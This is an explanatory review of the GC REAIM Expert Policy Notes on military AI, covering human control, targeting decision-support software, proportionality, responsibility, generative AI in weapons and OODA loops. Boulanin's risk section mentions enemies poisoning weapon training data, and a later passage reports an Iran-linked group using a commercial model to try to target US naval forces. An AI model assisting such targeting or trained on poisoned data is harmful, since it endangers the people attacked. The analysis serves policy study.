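# The Expert Policy Notes of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain

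## What the policy notes are and who wrote them

The GC REAIM Expert Policy Notes are a series of papers on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), published in April and May 2025. Most of the authors were advisers to the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an international panel that drew up guidance for states, armed forces and companies. Topics include targeting software, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation, the law of war and cobalt mining.

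The Dutch government launched the Commission (GC REAIM) in 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Three staff members of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank in the same city, ran the secretariat at the request of the Dutch foreign ministry. HCSS describes the Commission's purpose as mutual understanding among the many communities that work on the subject. Byung-se Yun, a former foreign minister of South Korea, chaired the Commission. By the end, seventeen commissioners served under him, and a separate expert advisory group had 31 members. They met in Washington, Seoul, South Africa, Abu Dhabi and The Hague between July 2024 and June 2025. The Commission closed in September 2025 with its final report, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025).

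### The basic terms

A commander who wants to destroy rocket launchers hidden in a valley could send up a small armed drone that circles the valley, compares its camera images with stored images of launchers, and dives on the first match. Nobody looks at the target before the drone hits it. Such a drone is an *autonomous weapon system*, which is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. UN diplomats usually call this a "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS.

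The other option is software that goes through surveillance footage and marks one truck on a map as a probable launcher. An officer then decides whether to attack the truck. Such software is an *AI decision-support system* (AI-DSS), which analyses data and recommends options to the people who make the decision. The distinction between the two is less clear than it seems, because an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it adds about as much judgment to the attack as the drone's operator did.

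*International humanitarian law* applies whichever option the commander picks. It governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what a force may attack, but not whether a state may go to war, which a different body of law covers. Its rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If the truck is parked beside a school, somebody has to weigh the likely deaths there against the value of destroying one launcher before the attack, using the information available at the time and without a formula that gives the answer.

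*Human control* is the requirement that people keep real influence over the use of force. Many writers prefer the term "meaningful human control", but they disagree about what would make it meaningful. Some say a person must approve each target. Others would accept the drone in the valley if people had tested it properly and limited where and for how long it could operate.

### How the series came about

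The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) paid for the notes. According to HCSS's *GC REAIM Publications*, the contents "do not represent the views of the Global Commission as a whole", and the authors had full discretion over their topics. The series therefore has no overall plan, and a missing subject is weak evidence that the Commission thought it unimportant.

The FCDO had some involvement in the Commission's work. GC REAIM acknowledges in its final report that the FCDO and the British defence ministry sent comments on the report, as did ministries from the Netherlands, Spain, South Korea, Kenya and Singapore.

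HCSS announced the series two weeks after it began, when six of the 19 notes were out, and promised the rest through April and May. Among the April notes, Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, examined how existing law fits new weapons, while Soliman (2025), in *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion*, argued about who should take part in the talks. In May, Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, and Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, both discussed the boundary between ethical principles and law. *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey's (2025) note on targeting software, is dated May on its cover and April on the next page.

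Commissioners and experts met in Abu Dhabi on 6–8 May to work on the draft of the final report (HCSS, 2025), hosted by TRENDS Research & Advisory, a local research institute. Three notes came out during the meeting. Persi Paoli and Afina, of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), wrote two of them, *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) and a note on the "nuts and bolts" of governance (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025). Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) wrote the third, on how responsibility varies with context.

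The series came out while the Commission was drafting its final report. Outside reviewers had sent the Commission comments in February and March, and a second round followed in July and August. The notes came early enough to change passages of the report, but probably too late to set its outline.

### The notes and their authors

Eighteen of the 19 notes can be identified. HCSS's publications page lists nine, six more are on its website as separate files, and its announcement describes another three, by Johnson, Miller and Park. HCSS doesn't explain why the page omits the others. An earlier version of the page, HCSS's *GC REAIM Expert Policy Note Series*, listed the first and third notes but not the second, Johnson's. It therefore seems more likely that the list was left unfinished than that HCSS withdrew any notes.

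Keketso Kgomosotho and Adebayo Okeowo, who were outside the advisory group, each wrote one of the six separate files. The final report thanks them for contributing to the series. Okeowo's *The Human Rights Implications of Extracting Minerals and Personal Data from Africa* (2025) traces military AI back to its raw materials. Searches under the names of the eleven experts who wrote none of these 18 notes found no others.

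The affiliations below come from HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map*, which has no entry for Meerveld, Kgomosotho or Okeowo. The titles of Johnson's, Miller's and Park's notes come from HCSS's announcement, which may have shortened them, as it did Yang's. The table omits the second halves of the five longest titles in the series.

| Author | Affiliation | Title | Month (2025) | Thesis or subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
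| Edson Prestes, Nayat Sánchez-Pi and Maria Vanina Martinez | Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul; Inria Chile; Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, Spain | Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding | April | Clear definitions and a structured taxonomy prevent misunderstanding about what AI can do. |
| James Johnson | University of Aberdeen | AI and Nuclear Stability | April | AI in nuclear systems could raise the risk of escalation; safety standards and human oversight would reduce it. |
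| Vincent Boulanin | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems | April | Militaries should be cautious, given the risks of accident, misuse and weaker human control. |
| Yang | Xiamen University | Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain: An Integrated Approach | April | Applying existing law to autonomous weapons and cyber operations takes context-specific analysis. |
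| Seumas Miller | Charles Sturt University | Collective Moral Responsibility and LAWS | April | Accountability must stay with people, which requires meaningful human control. |
| Mun-eon Park | Korea Institute for Defense Analyses | Restrictions on AI Weapons in Specific Situations | April | Humanitarian law could restrict autonomous weapons in some situations. |
| Soliman | Middle East Institute, US | The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion | April | Rules made without the Global South and middle powers will be unbalanced and unstable. |
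| Michael Raska | S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, Singapore | Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making | April or May | AI in the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting creates risks that need limiting. |
| Lindelauf and Meerveld | Netherlands Defence Academy (Lindelauf) | Context is Everything: Policy Implications of the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization Framework | May | What responsibility requires depends on the context of use. |
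| Persi Paoli and Afina | UNIDIR; Afina also University of Essex | The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain | May | The tactical side of governing military AI. |
| Afina and Persi Paoli | As above | The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence | May | Governance has to balance technical depth against practicality. |
| Zena Assaad and Adam Hepworth | Australian National University; Australian Army and University of New South Wales | A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI | April or May | Responsible AI as a systems-engineering task across the life cycle, from design to retirement. |
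| Ingvild Bode | University of Southern Denmark | Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI: The Case of Human Control | April or May | Human control as an emerging norm. |
| Ariel Conn, Zena Assaad and Catherine Tessier | IEEE Standards Association; Australian National University; ONERA, France | An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems | April or May | A way to assess autonomous and AI-enabled functions in weapons. |
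| Dorsey | Utrecht University | Proportionality under Pressure | April or May | Decision-support software puts pressure on the judgment that proportionality demands of a commander. |
| Liivoja | University of Queensland | Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law | May | How principles of responsible AI relate to international law. |
| Kgomosotho | Not on HCSS's map | New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles | May | New ethical terms have implications in international law. |
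| Okeowo | Not on HCSS's map | The Human Rights Implications of Extracting Minerals and Personal Data from Africa | May | Human rights law must help govern the extraction that supplies military AI. |

That makes 23 authors, and quite a few have served in the military. The biographies in HCSS (2024) describe Hepworth as a serving lieutenant colonel and the Australian Army's technical director for AI. Park is a retired colonel and military lawyer, Lindelauf flew Apache helicopters for the Dutch air force, and Persi Paoli spent 14 years as an officer in the Italian Navy. By contrast, one member of the group, "as a pacifist", would ban all military AI but thinks a ban improbable. It is unclear which member this is, because HCSS printed the identical statement under three names (Raska, Prestes and the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem), presumably by a copying error.

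Authors at European and Australian institutions dominate the list. Ruttkamp-Bloem, the only expert whom HCSS's map places in Africa, wrote none of the 18 known notes. Okeowo, who was outside the group, wrote the only note wholly about Africa.

### What the Commission itself told the United Nations

The Commission also published an interim text of its own in 2025, the *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. It was a contribution to a report that the UN Secretary-General was preparing under General Assembly resolution 79/239, on military AI and international security, adopted on 24 December 2024. Thompson Chengeta, a commissioner and law professor, wrote the first draft, and other commissioners and experts added to it. The United Nations included it in report A/80/78, which also contains a separate submission from AutoNorms, the research project that Bode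 leads.

The benefits GC REAIM mentions are better early warning, help with verifying arms-control agreements, and more precise targeting that could spare civilians. It gives more space to the risks: arms races, armed groups that get hold of commercial AI, domestic repression, faster escalation, and targeting errors that kill civilians or a force's own soldiers. It also warns that swarms of anti-personnel drones could amount to a new kind of weapon of mass destruction. The Commission cites no studies or incidents to support either list, and the two sometimes conflict. For example, it says that developing advanced military AI may deter aggressors and that doing so may speed up an arms race, but it doesn't say which is more likely.

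On human control, the Commission asks for "context-appropriate human judgement" over specific uses and decisions. It adds that autonomy by definition reduces the human role in operating a machine, so responsibility may have to rest on choices people make earlier in the system's life cycle. It considers existing law a solid foundation for governance, to which states could add codes of conduct, military doctrine and other non-binding tools.

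GC REAIM wrote that "this note does not yet include concrete proposals", but it did mention a few ideas that members had discussed. These included an Autonomous Incidents Agreement to stop encounters between autonomous systems from setting off a crisis, and a committee to issue guidelines on testing. "A number of" commissioners and experts regarded AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons as a red line, which implies that others did not yet agree. By September, Yun's foreword to the final report listed red lines on AI in nuclear decision-making among the Commission's proposals.

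The Commission expected to present its recommendations around the third REAIM summit, which the submission places in A Coruña, Spain, in September 2025. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) dates the delayed summit to 4–5 February 2026, more than four months after the Commission had closed.

### What the final report says about the experts

GC REAIM states in the opening pages of its final report that the experts' contributions, including the policy notes, "have informed aspects of this report". The chair and the commissioners are solely responsible for the report's views and recommendations, which do not necessarily reflect what the experts think.

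This makes influence hard to trace. When a recommendation resembles a note, the commissioners may have taken it from the note, from a meeting where the same expert spoke, or from the wider debate that the expert and the commissioners both drew on. The case for direct influence is strongest for Assaad, Conn and Dorsey, whom the Commission thanks for reviewing the text throughout the drafting.

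## Human judgment, control and responsibility in the use of force

Five of the notes deal with what people must still do themselves when AI helps to choose or attack targets. Dorsey, a lawyer who has worked on drone warfare for more than 15 years, writes about decision-support software. She thinks that many people overestimate an officer's ability to catch the software's mistakes when they assume it is safer than an autonomous weapon.

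### From target list to strike

Armed forces plan attacks through a *joint targeting cycle*, a procedure for choosing targets and matching weapons to them. Dorsey describes six phases, which need not run in strict order:

1. Commanders set the military goals and the outcome they want.
2. Staff find, verify and rank targets.
3. Analysts compare the available ways to strike each target and their likely effects.
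4. The commander decides on the attack and assigns aircraft, artillery or other forces to it.
5. The force carries out the attack and checks that it still complies with the law and the rules of engagement.
6. Staff assess the result and adjust future attacks.

Militaries use decision-support software mainly when developing targets, comparing weapons and carrying out an attack. It can search drone footage and intercepted signals for patterns that mark someone as a likely target, and help predict how many civilians a strike would kill. Dorsey gives less detail on its role during an attack. Her main worry is the commander's decision, although the software is used mostly before then. By the time the commander reviews the case, a program may already have proposed the target and estimated the civilian deaths.

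### Turning a judgment into a number

The law judges proportionality by what a *reasonable military commander* would do, meaning someone trained and competent who decides in good faith on the information available at the time. The commander has to consider how immediate the threat is, what the enemy intends, how far to trust ambiguous intelligence, and whether any of this has changed since the staff drew up the plan. Dorsey thinks this judgment is meant to be difficult, given the stakes, and cites conversations with senior military lawyers in support.

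Militaries began to replace parts of this judgment with numbers before AI arrived. Dorsey's main example is the *non-combatant casualty cutoff value*, the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher approval. The United States has used one, as have allies in the campaign against Islamic State. Dorsey also quotes an operator who told +972 Magazine in 2024 that Israeli forces could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, even if 20 civilians would die. "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist," the operator said. One interview is thin evidence about a whole army, but if the account is accurate, the cutoff was treated as permission to kill up to that many civilians without weighing their deaths against the military advantage.

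Dorsey doesn't really consider one defence of the cutoff, which is that on paper it can settle who has to approve a strike, while whoever approves it must still make the full legal judgment. She fears that in practice an officer will see a figure under the limit and assume the legal question is answered. She argues that AI makes this more likely because it produces such figures quickly, for many targets, and in a form that looks like the result of careful optimisation.

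An example with invented figures shows the problem and how software could make it worse. Suppose a force sets its cutoff at 10 deaths. The software finds a van that carries spare radio batteries to one enemy checkpoint, and estimates that a strike would kill six people in the market beside it. Because six is below the cutoff, the local commander may order the strike without asking anyone. The strike would still be unlawful, because six deaths are plainly excessive for destroying batteries that the enemy could replace by the next morning. The force could set a lower cutoff for minor targets, but then someone would have to judge how minor each target is, which is half of the judgment that the cutoff was meant to simplify.

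Then a drone shows that a bus has stopped at the market. A commander who hadn't seen the software's estimate might now expect 14 deaths. This commander starts from the software's estimate of six, adds a few for the bus and arrives at nine. That is under the cutoff, so the strike still doesn't need a superior's approval.

### What the software does to the commander

Psychologists call the drop from 14 to nine *anchoring*, because the first figure people see pulls their later estimates towards it. Dorsey describes three other effects. Automation bias leads officers to trust outputs they should question. *Deskilling* occurs when commanders follow recommendations for so long that they lose the ability to weigh a case themselves, which also weakens the lessons they draw after an attack. *Cognitive offloading* means leaving mental work to the software, assuming it has accounted for everything relevant.

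Her evidence that these effects occur in commanders is uneven. Her source for automation bias is a study of national security decisions, which is close to the subject. Her source for deskilling is a paper on AI-assisted design, and her source for cognitive offloading is a paper on how people judge their own memory. Her military example of automation bias is a target list so long that staff skip verifying targets, but workload may explain this as much as trust in the machine does. The effects are plausible in a headquarters, but her evidence does not show how large they are there.

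Dorsey asks armed forces and companies to study these risks and plan for them across the life cycle, and to train users against bias and deskilling. She wants them to watch for gradual changes in how officers reason, do more to limit civilian harm, and adopt safeguards that keep proportionality a matter of human judgment. She adds that diplomats should extend their talks on autonomous weapons to decision support. She doesn't describe any particular safeguard, but one that would fit her argument is to have commanders write down their own estimates of the deaths and the target's value before they see the software's. That would remove the anchor in the case of the van, but it would use up some of the time the software saves.

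### The case for decision support

Dorsey acknowledges that decision-support tools can help protect civilians and prevent violations of the law, but then discusses only their risks. Her argument therefore can't show that these tools increase civilian deaths overall.

One of her contrasts between people and machines also fails. She writes that "deterministic data processing disallows any kind of uncertainty", but two pages earlier she describes systems that estimate civilian harm by "probabilistic modelling", which exists to represent uncertainty. A narrower version of her point is still right, because the software may get the probabilities wrong, and even a perfect forecast of six deaths doesn't settle whether six is too many.

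*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argues for wider use. Its main example is the Maven Smart System. In 2022, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the system to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. By early 2026, every US combatant command had licences for it.

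They also point to errors in the work that software would replace. Large staffs and rigorous procedures didn't prevent the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or of the Kunduz hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. Planners of air campaigns have kept copies of their target lists in separate spreadsheets and slides, and the copies come to differ. If a building is moved to the no-strike list and a planner is still using yesterday's copy, the force may bomb it, which a shared database would prevent.

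This is a strong argument for better records, but it barely addresses proportionality. The figure of 20 against 2,000 measures labour, not accuracy or civilian deaths. It also means 1,980 fewer people who might notice a mistake. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge dangers including automation bias and cognitive offloading, note that image classifiers can be wrong with high confidence, and warn that leaders may cut people and time even further. They think the net effect on civilians will depend largely on the quality of implementation and oversight, a view close to Dorsey's.

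The CSET paper and Dorsey differ mainly over how militaries would use the time saved. The CSET paper, discussing ammunition supply, suggests that a force could spend it reviewing plans and exploring alternatives. Dorsey expects militaries to use it to get through the targeting cycle faster. The software itself does not determine which they will do.

### Control in name only

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, gives reasons to question how much control such a decision gives humans. States have endorsed human control or oversight in several declarations, but she argues that they have largely settled how much control is enough without discussing it, through the weapons they build and how they use them. The result is a social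 norm, a mostly unspoken understanding of what is appropriate.

Bode's longest historical account covers air defence systems, which 89 states operate in some form. From the 1960s, engineers automated these systems because low-flying anti-ship missiles arrived too fast for human operators to respond. On the French Crotale, the operator has only a limited time to override the sensor that the software has selected. Operators may have nothing to do for long stretches and then a few seconds to act, using a system they don't fully understand. Bode counts such problems among the factors in the downing of three airliners (Iran Air 655 in 1988, MH17 in 2014 and PS752 in 2020) and in two friendly fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

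Loitering munitions, such as the drone over the valley, make human control harder still. Some anti-personnel models can fly for six hours or reach targets 50 kilometres away, so the person who launches one may not know where it will strike. It can even be hard to find out whether a person is involved at all. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2, advertised it as having "both autonomous and manual modes". After a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it autonomously, the company insisted that an operator performs every mission.

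Bode concludes that states have come to accept a reduced form of control as appropriate, without intending to. She shows convincingly that control is often weak, but it is harder to show from states' practice that they accept this as a norm. A navy that lets a gun fire automatically at missiles over open sea hasn't thereby agreed to let one fire automatically at people in a city. Her main remedy is sound whether or not states have accepted the norm. She wants governments to specify what each person is there to do, such as correct errors, be accountable, slow decisions down or stop the system in an emergency. These roles need different powers.

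At UN discussions in Geneva in June 2026, Bode (2026) put the problem in terms of human *agency*, the intentional capacity to act and affect outcomes. She calls control "nominal" when people appear to perform a legal or ethical function but lack the time, information or mental capacity for it. She proposed that users be able to check the system's outputs against other intelligence, challenge them and report back to its developers. She also proposed that armed forces keep records that carry known limits and concerns along the chain of command. Her proposals are more concrete than Dorsey's list, although checking outputs also takes time.

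Park (2025) argues in *Restrictions on AI Weapons in Specific Situations* that an operator who can't understand or review a weapon system's decision, and approves it as "a rubber stamp", has killed only in a formal sense, and that the machine is the actual killer. Park would therefore have states review such a weapon as if it were autonomous, so that an army couldn't escape the stricter rules for autonomous weapons by adding an approval button.

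### Who answers for a wrongful death

Some philosophers believe that autonomous weapons open a *responsibility gap*. They argue that when such a weapon kills the wrong people, the operator didn't pick the target, the programmer couldn't foresee the case, and nobody can sensibly blame a machine. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, denies that there is a gap in moral responsibility. Miller argues that leaders who know, or should know, that a weapon is unpredictable and deploy it anyway are responsible for the harm, because they could foresee that it would act in unexpected ways even if they didn't foresee the particular death. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility.

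Miller calls this collective responsibility, meaning the joint responsibility of individuals. In his example, a soldier reports a man laying a bomb, analysts confirm it from drone video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires, killing the man. Each is morally responsible for the death, jointly with the others, even if only the commander is accountable under the army's rules.

Legal responsibility is harder to establish. Park expects that without human control a wrongful death would often count as unforeseeable, and that a person's conduct would probably not count as its legal cause. Miller accepts that a legal gap may exist. In an October 2025 journal article, Miller (2025) proposes closing such gaps by redesigning military roles. If the army writes a duty into the role of the commander who deploys the weapon, it can discipline that commander for neglecting the duty, and in some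 cases a court could convict. This should work for failures that can be described in advance, such as deploying an untested system. It helps less when everyone has performed their role as written and the weapon still kills the wrong people.

Miller's argument also depends heavily on the assumption that training can keep analysts from relying too much on the AI's selections, but he gives no evidence for this. If Dorsey and Bode are right about decisions under time pressure, then under joint responsibility an analyst could share the blame for an error they had no real chance to catch.

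### Which weapons, and where

Miller classifies weapons by how much control a person has over their firing. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon fires only when a person decides it should. With a human *on the loop*, it can fire by itself, but a person can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene after activation. Miller would ban out-of-the-loop weapons and permit some on-the-loop weapons. His test case is a warship under attack by more aircraft than its crew could handle, with no civilians in the area and a built-in delay that lets an operator stop the response.

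Park finds it "very difficult to see" why anyone would design a weapon that nobody can override. Jamming is an obvious reason. An enemy who cuts the radio link removes the override, and a drone that abandons its mission whenever it loses contact is of little use where jamming is widespread. Park accepts this limitation. Under his rules, a weapon that has lost contact may defend itself only by non-lethal means, and an unmanned submarine out of contact may clear mines but not fire torpedoes.

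HCSS summarised Park's position as human control "before, during, and after attacks". Before an attack, this means testing, verification and legal review. During it, operators must understand what the system reports and have time to stop it. Park extends the duty of precaution to measures taken after an accident. Park would allow autonomous weapons where only combatants are present, or where anyone can tell civilians from combatants by their appearance, but not in city fighting where the two mix. The weapons could also target military installations and munitions. For sites with both civilian and military uses, such as power plants, Park wavers between requiring human approval and prohibiting the weapons.

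Park would also allow an autonomous attack if its military advantage "mathematically outweighs" the damage to civilians. Dorsey rejects any such arithmetic. Park's table of permitted cases narrows the dispute by excluding every attack that is likely to kill civilians, such as one on the van beside the market. The comparison would still apply to, say, a row of ammunition stores and a few civilian buildings, but even there it can mislead. To keep it predictable, Park leaves out most indirect and long-term harm, such as the effects of a ruined water supply, which makes the harm to civilians look smaller than it is.

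The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) is stricter than Park on both points. It calls for banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting all others to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Park would let autonomous weapons attack enemy fighters and, in some cases, damage civilian buildings.

Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025), in *Context is Everything*, doubt that one standard can fit all military uses. Both work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, and Meerveld is a lieutenant colonel in the air force. They classify operations by five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), five types of activity and three levels of conflict, which gives 75 contexts. An underwater drone that hunts for mines has to interpret noisy signals in real time, so its operators need to see its confidence level at once. Satellite operators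 usually have hours or days to avoid a collision, so they can audit the calculation.

The level of control varies in the same way. Meerveld and Lindelauf write that ethical and legal standards demand "full human control over weapon systems" in high-intensity combat. Software that defends a computer network often acts without human oversight of each step, so people have to control it through its design and by keeping its behaviour traceable.

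None of the classification's three dimensions covers whether civilians are nearby. An attack on an isolated trench and one on a crowded apartment block can fall into the same context, because both can be offensive land operations in a high-intensity war. Yet Miller, Park and the ICRC care most about the presence of civilians. Officers, engineers, ethicists and lawyers would have to consider it in the discussions that Meerveld and Lindelauf want them to hold about each context. Their other proposal, a database of military AI incidents, could supply evidence that Dorsey lacks, especially if armed forces also recorded how often officers overruled the software and whether they were right to do so.

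The Commission's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement" is broad enough to fit all five notes. Dorsey uses it too, though the commissioners may not have taken it from her. The committee that drafted the final report included Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the study of automation bias that Dorsey cites, and Jeroen van den Hoven, who co-wrote an account of meaningful human control that Miller cites.

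In a case like his warship example, Miller accepts an operator who can only override the weapon. Park probably would too, since the attackers are combatants and a person can still stop the weapon. Meerveld and Lindelauf's "full human control" seems to forbid it, though they don't define "full". Bode's history raises the harder question of how the crew knows that no civilians are present. In 1988 an American warship shot down Iran Air 655, an airliner, after mistaking it for an attacking fighter.

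## Unreliable systems, faster decisions and nuclear escalation

Better perception might have saved the passengers of Iran Air 655. In *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, Boulanin (2025) sees better perception as one of three benefits of generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. Generative AI produces new text, images or code after training on large amounts of similar material.

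Developers could use generated images to train a weapon to recognise targets in bad light, although computer-vision researchers disagree about whether such data help. Models that process both images and text could also identify how things in a scene relate to each other. If a robot's camera shows people running towards an object, the model can generate possible explanations, which might help a weapon distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

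The second benefit is in human-machine interaction. A soldier could give a spoken order, and the model would turn it into code that the machine runs. Boulanin calls the third benefit adaptiveness. Older autonomous systems can handle only situations their designers foresaw, whereas a generative model could draw on general knowledge, simulate a few options and pick a new route.

Boulanin sorts the risks into three classes:

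- **Accidental risks** arise when people use the weapon as intended and it still does harm, for example by mistaking a civilian bus for a military vehicle.
- **Misuse and adversarial risks** come from people who turn the technology to other ends. An enemy could plant corrupted examples in the training data, which is easier when the data come from the internet.
- **Structural risks** come from the way a technology changes war as a whole. If operations speed up, commanders have less time to think and rely more on machines.

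The capabilities that make these systems useful can also cause accidents. For example, a model that turns speech into a plan can misinterpret the speech. Boulanin imagines a weapon crossing into enemy territory as a result, which its commander never intended.

### Why Boulanin expected slow adoption

In April 2025 Boulanin expected generative AI to enter weapons slowly, beginning with functions such as maintenance and navigation. Armed forces want assurance that a weapon will work in conditions nobody planned for, and many impressive prototypes went no further because their developers couldn't give that assurance. Generative models often fabricated answers, and nobody had a robust way to estimate how often they would.

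Data was another obstacle. A procurement agency would distrust a model trained on the open internet, so developers would need military data. The people who label it would need security clearances and often military expertise.

He also listed pressures that could speed up deployment. A state might field an unready system for prestige, as the Soviet Union did with satellites it knew were likely to fail. It might also do so because it was at war, as when Ukraine relaxed its certification of new systems. AI companies might push for faster deployment too, because their models are expensive to train and defence contracts bring in money.

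### Reducing the risk or avoiding it

Boulanin considers three responses to the risk: accept it, avoid it by pausing or abandoning the technology, or reduce it. He rules out acceptance because the technology's limits are well documented. He finds a pause reasonable in principle, but expects the United States, China and Russia to reject one, and to distrust each other even if they agreed. He therefore settles on reducing the risk. Because he thinks generative AI mostly worsens old problems, he takes his measures from the UN talks on autonomous weapons and the REAIM summits.

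| Type | Measures |
|---|---|
| Technical | Test the weapon in the circumstances where the force expects to use it. Limit its targets, area, duration and scale of operation. Prevent it from changing its mission without human control. Check datasets for bias and reduce automation bias. |
| Institutional | Carry out legal reviews and train operators. Tell commanders and legal advisers when they may lawfully use the weapon. Set up internal reporting of possible violations. |
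| Policy | Don't use the weapon if the force can't anticipate and control its effects. Publish a national policy on military AI. |

For AI in particular, he adds that developers should test each system for one well-defined use and validate it again after every significant update.

The argument about trust is stronger against a pause that depends on agreement between rivals than against a state abstaining on its own. If a model can't tell a bus from an armoured vehicle, an army loses little by keeping it out of its weapons, whatever its rivals do. Boulanin's own measures also support abstaining. He would forbid using a weapon whose effects the force can't anticipate, and he writes that no formal method exists for evaluating these models and that tests can't cover every situation. For a weapon that picks targets in a city, his policy of reducing the risk is therefore very close to one of avoiding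 it.

Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, wants governments to keep generative AI from controlling or guiding any weapon until developers can predict its *hallucinations*, meaning the outputs it makes up. She doesn't think supervision solves the problem, because operators who get many false reports under time pressure may stop checking them. She would lift the ban only after researchers can model when hallucinations occur and how large the errors are, and engineers have a science of testing and certification, with physical test ranges. By her count, military drones went through 30 years of development before their first deployment in 1995, while generative AI had no military development.

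Much of Cummings's evidence is out of date. She cites studies in which GPT-4 produced a successful plan in about 12% of attempts and a correct route in about 10%, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. She also writes that neural networks give a different output every time they run, which is wrong. Chatbots' answers vary mainly because developers set them to pick words partly at random, and that setting can be switched off.

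Her main point doesn't depend on either claim. A model that fails once in 10,000 cases is still hard to use safely if nobody knows which case it will be. But people fail unpredictably too, and she doesn't compare the models with the crews they would assist or replace. Banning models until their errors are predictable could exclude a system that makes fewer errors than people do.

As the models improve, a state gives up more by abstaining, and Boulanin's worry about rivals matters more. A prohibition is easiest to keep while the technology is bad, but it is also least needed then, because a sensible army is least likely to use the technology anyway.

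### What armed forces did next

Three months after Boulanin's note, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including "warfighting", and these prototypes became the basis of tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

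Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that users of Maven, the targeting and command software, were working with ChatGPT and Grok by September 2026. Maven had more than 100,000 users by then, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that users liked the newer ChatGPT and found Grok "way faster", but he didn't say whether Grok was more accurate.

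These deployments put generative models into software for staff, and none of the reports describes a model steering or firing a weapon, so Boulanin's forecast holds for weapons in the narrow sense. He also expected militaries to use generative AI for intelligence analysis and logistics. But he had urged caution about targeting and battle management software as well, and militaries adopted that software quickly. Several of his measures are hard to apply to such software. A force can confine a drone to one valley for an hour, but it is harder to define an equivalent limit for a model that summarises intelligence for a targeting team.

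Boulanin thought companies might lobby armed forces to relax their safety requirements, but he was partly wrong about where the pressure would come from. In 2026 Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon demanded their use for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the two went to court. Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, thinks the argument over such limits distracts from the more basic problem that the models are too inaccurate for war.

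CBS News reported in *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* that an Iran-linked group used Anthropic's model Claude to try to target American naval forces. This is a simpler form of misuse than corrupting a weapon's training data.

### The observe-orient-decide-act loop

Armed forces value speed partly because of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown fighters in Korea. Boyd described combat as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). A pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it is and what its pilot intends, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out. The manoeuvre changes the situation, so the loop begins again. A pilot who completes the loop faster can manoeuvre again before the opponent has understood the last manoeuvre, so the opponent reacts to a situation that no longer exists.

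Boyd thought orientation mattered most. Two pilots can see the same aircraft and understand it differently, depending on their training, experience and culture.

Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, worries most about this step. He foresees a loop in which software combines data from satellites, drones and radar, models interpret it, and automated systems increasingly decide and act. A model trained on past conflicts may work well in exercises but fail when an enemy does something new, and an enemy who knows this can feed it false signals. Raska calls the resulting confusion a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of varying reliability each reinterpret events and officers can't check their work in time.

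Intelligence gathering can also reinforce earlier conclusions. An expert told Raska that militaries direct their sensors according to what they have already analysed, and analyse what they already believe they need to know. If software concludes that the launchers are at the eastern end of the valley, the force might send all its drones there and collect more pictures of that end without checking the west.

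Raska makes four recommendations. Military schools should teach officers to question what the software produces. Armed forces should make someone responsible for its outputs in every phase and make sure commanders can override it. Developers should test systems against deception and validate their data. International rules should cover surveillance and command networks as well as weapons.

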